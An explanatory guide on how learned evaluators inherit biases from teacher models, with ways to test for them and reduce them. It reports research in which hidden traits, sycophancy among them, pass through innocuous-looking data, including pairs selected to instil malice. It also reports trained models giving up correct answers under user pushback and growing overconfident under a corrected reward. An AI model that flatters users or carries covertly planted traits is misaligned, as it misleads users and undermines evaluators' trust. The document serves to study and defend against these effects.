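Reading the data a teacher model produced can fail to reveal its faults, as experiments on subliminal learning show. Anthropic describes experiments in which a teacher with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer the same animal. The effect was not reliable when the teacher and student started from different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because they came from the same checkpoint.

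Later work found the effect in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained a student on a teacher's paraphrases of unrelated texts, where the teacher had a favourite animal. This raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 points, with a similar effect when the texts expressed dislike of it. But *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that transmission varies with the trait, the task and the model.

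In all these cases, the teacher wrote the text the student learned from. A teacher that only labels responses can pass on much less, since each label carries a single bit of information.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference labels, which carry one bit per pair, are enough to pass on a judge's bias. A neutral Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy acted as the judge and was instructed that it loved cats. For each list, the researchers calculated how much more probable this instruction made it under the judge. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the writer's preference for cats by 5.47 points relative to a control, and DPO on the reversed labels lowered it by 7.87.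 The effect was also clear for lions and was weakest for pandas.

This set-up makes transmission much easier than ordinary labelling would. Subtracting the judge's neutral score removes what a judge normally responds to, such as whether a list follows the instructions, and leaves little except the cat preference. The judge and student were also copies of the same model.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) used a judge's full score to train a student model. The student, a small Llama or Qwen model, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored the lists by the probability it assigned to them. Reinforcement learning then favoured lists that scored above average. For comparison, a second copy of the student was trained with a judge that had a different favourite animal. In the main experiment, the judge and student came from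 the same model.

The researchers tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two for invalid output. In 17 combinations, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in twenty such findings should be false. In two of the combinations, the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared.

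The effects were small. A typical value on the paper's scale was 0.035, which means that the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between the two students by a factor of about

$$e^{2\times0.035}\approx1.07$$

If one student was equally likely to give either name, the other would give its judge's favourite 51.7% of the time. The researchers also sampled the answers students actually gave in twelve combinations and found a shift in only two, which could be due to chance given the number of tests.

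Transfer was not detectable in any combination when the judge came from the other model family or was an 8-billion-parameter model, even one from the student's own family. These judges' preferences were still present, but they led the judges to favour different lists, which did not move the student in the same direction. Kim and Choi note that an effect could exist without being detected. They also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, with 40 pairs of training runs in each of twelve settings. Seven settings showed transfer at some point in training, and in four of those the student's answers also changed. Not every shift was towards the judge's preference.

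### When a different model family doesn't help

These results might suggest that choosing a teacher from another family removes the risk. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show that it doesn't if the teacher selects which examples to keep. Their method starts with an ordinary preference dataset and an instruction *s*, such as one to answer in Spanish. For a prompt *p* and response *r*, a model calculates how much the instruction changes the response's probability:

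$$\Delta(p,r)=\ln P(r\mid s,p)-\ln P(r\mid p)$$

Each pair's score is Δ for the preferred response minus Δ for the rejected one, and the method keeps the highest-scoring pairs. None of the selected pairs contains Spanish, yet a model trained on them answers in Spanish. Each selected pair is only slightly more compatible with the instruction than average, but these slight tendencies are in the same direction and add up over thousands of pairs.

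The effect occurs across model families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs from a public set of 740,000 to encourage sycophancy or malice. The OLMo model and four unrelated models all showed more of the trait when trained on these pairs than when trained on a random selection.

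The type of data probably explains much of the contrast with Kim and Choi's experiments. Lists of invented words or numbers give a judge little to use except quirks of its own model. Real conversations contain many weak cues to a persona or an attitude, and different models trained on similar text will tend to interpret those cues the same way. The OLMo model also kept only the most suitable 3% of the pairs, which concentrates the effect.

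Something similar happened by accident in the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which it abandoned a correct answer after a user objected rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Half of the preference pairs used Qwen3-32B's response as the preferred one and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and these pairs caused most of the rise. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

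The pairs themselves looked harmless. Users made a factual correction in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and the preferred response never wrongly gave in to one. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Pairs drawn from 23 models and labelled by a GPT judge had less than half the effect. OLMo apparently learned to respond more like the large Qwen model and less like the small one, and acquired the large model's sycophancy in the process. This is a harmful consequence of the shortcut that Curci and colleagues described, in which a pair's label reveals which model wrote each response.

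### What this means for evaluators

All of these hidden-trait experiments trained models that write responses, and none tested whether a trained evaluator's verdicts changed. However, DPO also produces an implicit reward model, so the OLMo model in Blank and colleagues' study probably gives higher scores to text in the large Qwen model's style. An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs might do so too. This doesn't mean that either would prefer a response that gives in to a user over one that holds firm. The researchers didn't test that, so a team would have to measure it.

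The experiments show that reading or filtering the training data can't rule out hidden traits in an evaluator. They also suggest that the risk is higher when one teacher writes all the preferred responses or selects which examples to keep, and lower when the teacher only labels responses written by many other models.

A hidden trait also matters less in an evaluator that only ranks finished responses than in one that provides rewards for training. A slight preference for owls has no effect on pairs that don't mention owls, but a small preference can influence a model over many steps of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues recommend building the evaluator from a relative of the model in training, but that is the arrangement in which traits passed in Kim and Choi's experiments. The effects were so small that the advice still seems right for most teams, as long as they test for the traits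 they would most regret.

### A short battery of tests

The tests require the evaluator under test and a control built from the same base model but trained on human labels for the same pairs. If resources allow, the team should add a third evaluator, built from the same base model and trained on labels from an unrelated teacher. If people have relabelled only some of the pairs, the team should compare the control with a version of the evaluator under test trained on only those pairs.

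| Test | What to measure | Result that points to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs with one response by the teacher | Error bias | Clearly higher than the control's |
| The same pairs after a neutral model rewrites both responses in one style | Change in error bias | A large fall, if people say the rewriting kept the content |
| Responses by a model trained on the teacher's answers | Error bias | Higher than for comparable models with no link to the teacher |
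| Pairs that differ mainly in length, layout or flattery | Errors against human labels | The teacher makes the same errors and the control makes fewer |
| Pairs in which a user wrongly objects to a correct answer | How often the response that gives in wins | Higher than the control's |

The team can make the last set with little work. It starts with questions that have an answer key, adds an objection such as "Are you sure? I think that's wrong", and writes one reply that keeps the correct answer and one that drops it. The team already knows which reply is better, so no one has to label the pairs. The two replies should be about equally long and polite, or the test will measure length and politeness instead. Similar sets can cover rudeness, political slant or any other trait that would do harm in the intended use.

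No list of traits is complete. To look for others, the team can have people read the 100 pairs on which the evaluator and the control disagree most, as in Luo and colleagues' discrepancy search. The team can also use Hu and colleagues' SALVE method, which searches for an instruction that would make an untrained model fit the training data better, then has the model put that instruction into words. From lists of numbers written by a model with a favourite animal, SALVE recovered an instruction naming the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also found the trait in data that hadn't changed the student's behaviour. On the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or malice, at least one of three attempts usually described the trait. SALVE has worked on data that researchers built or selected to contain a trait, so finding no trait in ordinary data is weak evidence that none is there.

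With 200 pairs, as in the earlier example, an error bias of 20 points has a 95% margin of about 12 points, and 400 pairs would reduce that to about 9. A difference of 5 points between the evaluator and its control could therefore easily be chance. As with transfer gaps, it's worth training each evaluator with two or three seeds.

If the evaluator and both comparison evaluators show the same bias, the teacher is probably not its main source. The bias may come from the responses in the training pairs, which all three share, or from the base model, whose biases can persist after training on tens of thousands of pairs. If only the two evaluators trained on model-written labels show the bias, their teachers probably share it, and replacing one teacher with the other won't remove it.

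## Reducing inherited bias

A team that has traced an evaluator's bias to its teacher can change the teacher, repair the labels, adjust the training, or correct the evaluator's aggregate results. Correcting the aggregate results doesn't change individual verdicts, so it also works with an evaluator that someone else trained.

### Several teachers instead of one

The simplest change is to have several strong models label each pair and take the majority verdict. If three models are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If half of each model's errors fall on the same pairs for all three, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 13%, and in about three quarters of those cases all three models are wrong. A vote should therefore weaken one model's bias toward its own responses, because there is no particular reason for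 the others to share it. It won't remove a bias toward long answers that all three have.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much strong models share. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

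$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best single judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a team would need human labels to know which judge that was.

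Choosing judges from different model families helped very little. The correlation between errors was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these errors may be minority readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

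*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the teachers a team would most want to combine probably share the most mistakes. Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

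Before paying for a second or third teacher, a team can have each candidate label about 200 pairs from its human check set and calculate φ. Kohli's estimates were stable at about that size. The team can also use these labels to check whether one candidate is less biased than the rest. If so, switching to that teacher may work better than voting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* trained judges on written reasons from different teachers, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each judge. The choice of teacher noticeably changed how biased the final judge was.

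### Repairing the labels and reasons

Labels by construction don't depend on the teacher's judgment, but many tasks don't allow them. For those tasks, Liu, Li and colleagues, whose experiments showed that judges inherit a preference for GPT-4's responses, developed AGDe-Judge, a method for cleaning the training data. It adds a second, usually weaker model, called the assistant, which shouldn't share the teacher's bias toward its own responses.

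In the first stage, the assistant labels the same pairs as the teacher. The researchers used 1,000 pairs on which the two agreed to train a small Llama 2 model with DPO, then used that model as an implicit reward model to check the rest of the data. For each pair, they subtracted the model's score for the response labelled worse from its score for the response labelled better, leaving out the constant β, and kept pairs with a margin above 5. A margin of 5 means that training raised the probability of the response labelled better, relative to the other, by a factor of about 150. A low or negative margin means that the label doesn't fit what the model learned from the agreed pairs.

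In the second stage, the assistant lists the severe flaws in both responses, such as answering the wrong question. It then uses that list to rewrite the teacher's explanation so that a severe flaw counts for more than vivid wording or extra citations. In the third stage, the judge trains on the remaining labels and the new explanations.

The table compares judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. OffsetBias contains pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse response.

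| Training data | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 57.1% | 46.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% | 58.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 69.5% | 56.5% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 71.5% | 56.5% | 91.5% |
| AGDe-Judge, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 39.1% | 71.5% | 59.8% | 94.7% |
| AGDe-Judge, GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 37.3% | 71.6% | 60.8% | 94.5% |

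AGDe-Judge more than doubled accuracy on OffsetBias compared with training on GPT-4's data alone, but it still chose the worse GPT-4 response in about 61% of pairs. It was also more accurate on five of six ordinary tests, and about 1.5 points behind on RewardBench. Each test had at most 1,000 pairs, so gaps of a point or two could be due to chance.

With Qwen as the assistant, most of the improvement on OffsetBias came from Qwen's data, since training on that data alone gave 36.0%. The full method mainly recovered accuracy that training on Qwen's data alone had lost on other benchmarks. A team short of time could also average the weights of a judge trained on GPT-4's data and one trained on Qwen's, which gave 34.0% on OffsetBias and 72.0% on MT-Bench.

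Rewriting the reasons reduced the bias more than filtering the labels did. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, filtering alone gave 27.4% on OffsetBias and rewriting alone gave 33.5%, but rewriting alone also lowered MT-Bench to 67.9%. OffsetBias accuracy also depended heavily on the margin threshold. It was 27.7% with a threshold of 0, 39.1% with 5 and 23.9% with 10, where too few pairs remained. The thresholds were compared on the same tests that supply the main results, so 39.1% may be optimistic, and a team should set its own threshold using human labels.

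The method depends on the assistant not sharing the teacher's bias. Suppose the teacher wrongly prefers its own response in 30% of the pairs where that response is worse, and the assistant is also wrong in 30% of them. If their errors are independent, they agree on the wrong label in 9% of these pairs and on the right one in 49%, so about 16% of the agreed labels are wrong. If two thirds of the assistant's errors fall on the same pairs as the teacher's, they agree on the wrong label in 20% and on the right one in 60%, so a quarter of the agreed labels are wrong. The checking model then learns the shared bias and gives large margins to the labels that reflect it. Liu, Li and colleagues tested only GPT-4 as the teacher. A team should first measure the assistant's bias on human-labelled pairs that include the teacher's responses.

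Some labels are wrong because the teacher model wasn't given the user's preferences. In early experiments by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, language models produced better labels when given a written statement of the preferences behind each pair.

### Balancing length and style

If the teacher overrates long answers, the team can change the mix of training pairs so that length predicts the label less well. For example, if the longer response wins in 6,500 of 10,000 pairs, the team can keep all 3,500 pairs in which the shorter one wins and a random 3,500 of the others. Length alone then no longer predicts the label. Giving the larger group a lower weight has the same effect without discarding data. The same approach works for lists, bold text or any other feature that a program can count. The team should balance the pairs within each subject, not just overall.

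People sometimes prefer the longer answer for good reason, so an even split is often the wrong target. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a judge for length and then had it pick the best few responses. The correction helped on LLMBar, where people's choices don't follow length, but hurt on a set of summaries where length correlated with human scores at 0.79. The human check set can supply a better target. If people prefer the longer response in 55% of pairs, the team should keep about 4,280 of the 6,500 pairs instead of 3,500. This fixes only the proportion, and some of the remaining labels will still be wrong.

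### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when developers correct one bias in a reward model and then train a model against the corrected score. Reward models usually overrate several related features, so if a correction reduces the reward for one, training can push the model towards the others.

The main experiment used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each penalty level.

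| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions without answer choices | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became overconfident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, though, so a team that ran only that test would have missed the damage. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, which shows that the penalty was responsible. One likely mechanism is that dropping expressions of doubt reduces the length penalty and also raises the reward model's score, since reward models tend to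 favour confident answers. However, the experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because a strong penalty might also have cut reasoning that the model needed. The penalty also acted on the reward, so whether balanced training data has the same side effect remains untested.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models with best-of-N selection. The first was a local regression on length, like the one that overcorrected in Shinoda and colleagues' tests. On a set of chat prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools all the prompts, whereas best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt. When responses to the same prompt were compared, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger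 than the original preference for longer ones. On mathematics problems, the same four favoured longer responses more than they had before the correction. The length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. The second correction, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal states, still improved results for four of the five models.

No score on a fixed test set can rule out this problem. The researchers prove this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, differing only in the model that training starts from. The correction works in the first case, works but strengthens another bias in the second, only strengthens another bias in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. Every test-set score is identical in all four, even if the test includes the true quality of each response. Correcting several biases together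 doesn't avoid the problem if the team checks the result only on fixed data. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

They recommend a way to check a correction but don't offer a better one. A team runs best-of-N or a short training run with the original score and again with the corrected one, using at least two starting models from different lineages. It then compares the results on correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. This check can reveal changes only in the features the team measures.

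### Correcting an average with human labels

When a team wants only an average, such as a win rate, it can subtract the evaluator's error from the result without changing the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator compares a new chat model with the old one on 10,000 pairs and gives the new model a 60% win rate. People label a random 500 of these pairs and give the new model 54%, while the evaluator gives it 61% on the same 500. The evaluator overstates the win rate by about 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%.

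Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Write *f* for the evaluator's verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), *h* for the human one, *N* for the number of pairs the evaluator judged and *n* for the number people labelled. The standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h - f)}{n}}$$

The first term is tiny with 10,000 pairs, so running the evaluator on ten times as many would hardly reduce the margin. The margin depends mostly on how often the evaluator and people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 105 of the 500 pairs, with the evaluator favouring the new model in 70 and people favouring it in 35. The 95% margin is then about 4 points, and the true win rate could be anywhere from 49% to 57%. If they disagreed on only 45 pairs, split 40 to 5, the correction would still be 7 points but the margin would be 2.7.

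The 500 human labels alone would have given 54% with a margin of 4.4 points, so the evaluator's 10,000 verdicts narrowed the margin very little. Averaging the two estimates with the best weights, about 56% on the corrected estimate and 44% on the human average, gives 53.4% with a smaller margin of 3.6 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of false approval and false rejection into the estimate.

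The labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pairs being evaluated, and the evaluator must not have trained on them. The correction applies only to the comparison that produced it. An evaluator that overrates one model by 7 points may underrate another, so each new model needs its own human labels.

Correcting the average doesn't fix individual verdicts. The team knows that the evaluator favours the new model too often, but not in which of the other 9,500 pairs it does so. The correction can't fix a training reward either, because subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change the result of best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

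### How many labels the correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such corrections can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then *n* human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

human labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.33, so the 500 labels can never be worth more than about 750.

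Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof assumes right-or-wrong verdicts and labels for a random sample, and it covers every method that gives the correct answer on average. A similar limit holds for the standard correction when the judge gives probabilities. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it can at best cut the number of human labels to a quarter.

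This condition suits exams better than win rates. If an evaluator agrees with people on 79% of pairs and the new model wins 54% of them, the condition isn't met, so the factor of two isn't a strict limit. The general formula still applies, and when the win rate is near 50% and errors are equally common in both directions, it implies that an evaluator has to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs to save more than half the labels.

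High agreement with the answer key doesn't always save labels. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the key 95% of the time but saves no labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, the best possible saving was below half, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The limit also allows larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a team has enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

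### Sending only some pairs to people

Human labels improve training more when people label the pairs that the teacher model probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label a whole dataset, trained a reward model on the result, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. It kept the labels with strong agreement, automatically reversed those with strong disagreement, and had people label pairs ranked just above the reversed ones. It then trained the next reward model on the labels that looked safest and the human labels, which were repeated several times to give them more weight, and started the process again.

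On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On a set of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Each human label produced about 16 times the gain of a label for a randomly chosen pair on the first dataset, and about 5 times on the second. Chat models trained on the resulting data also did slightly better than ones trained on all the human labels (58.1% against 55.7% on the first dataset), as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough by itself. Without the repetition and the filtering, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

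The accuracies are surprisingly high. Other reward models trained on this helpfulness and harmlessness data get about 72% of its test pairs right, so the test in this experiment may have been easier or had cleaner labels.

This kind of routing can miss inherited bias because it picks out labels that don't fit the general pattern, and a consistent bias is part of the pattern. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do the same. Its predictions will then closely match those labels, so they won't be sent to people for checking. The automatic step could even reverse correct labels that favour a short answer. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues do have people check a few of the labels that look safest, but fewer than one pair in a thousand.

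Sending people only the pairs on which several models disagree also misses errors that the models share. In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Having people label the other 681, about two thirds of the data, would have exposed about 90% of the majority's errors but missed those 29. Passing difficult cases to another model is cheaper, but it brought only small gains in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* because the second model tended to be wrong on the same cases. A team that routes pairs should therefore also send people a random sample and some pairs chosen to test for the suspected bias, such as those in which the teacher wrote one response.

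### Dividing a labelling budget

A label used for training can't also serve as an independent check. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, worked out the best division for a team that wants an accurate average and has *n* human labels. The model trains on *s* of them and the remaining *n* − *s* correct its errors. If the variance of the errors after training is *as*<sup>−α</sup> + *b*, where *b* is the part that more training can't remove, the team should choose *s* to minimise

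$$\frac{as^{-\alpha} + b}{n - s}$$

If *b* is zero, the best share of labels to use for training is α/(1 + α), or a third when α is 0.5. Otherwise the best share is smaller, and it shrinks as the budget grows. For example, with α = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, a team with 1,000 labels should train on about 177 of them, and a team with 10,000 on about 1,050. Training is worthwhile only if it removes a larger share of the variance than the share of labels it uses. For the team with 1,000 labels, training leaves errors with a variance of about 0.18. If the human labels themselves have a variance of 0.25, that is a reduction of about 30%, compared with the 18% of labels used.

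Ye and colleagues tested the rule on wine ratings, where their method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy as a plain average of human labels. With very few labels, putting examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues didn't test learned evaluators.

A team that will use its evaluator for best-of-N or reinforcement learning needs accurate verdicts on individual pairs, so it should use more of its labels for training than this rule suggests, while still keeping enough to detect the bias. With 2,000 labels, it might set aside 500 random pairs for the final check and 300 for choosing teachers, thresholds and penalties. The remaining 1,200 can go into training, most of them on pairs that the teacher probably mislabelled. Keeping the 500 separate matters because a team that tries twenty settings on the same pairs will probably choose one that did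 well partly by chance.

The check labels can be spread unevenly over subjects. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) derives a square-root rule for survey questions. Applied to an evaluator whose errors have four times as much variance in law as in chat, the rule would give law twice as many labels. The team then has to correct each subject separately before combining the results, because the labelled pairs no longer match the overall mix of subjects.
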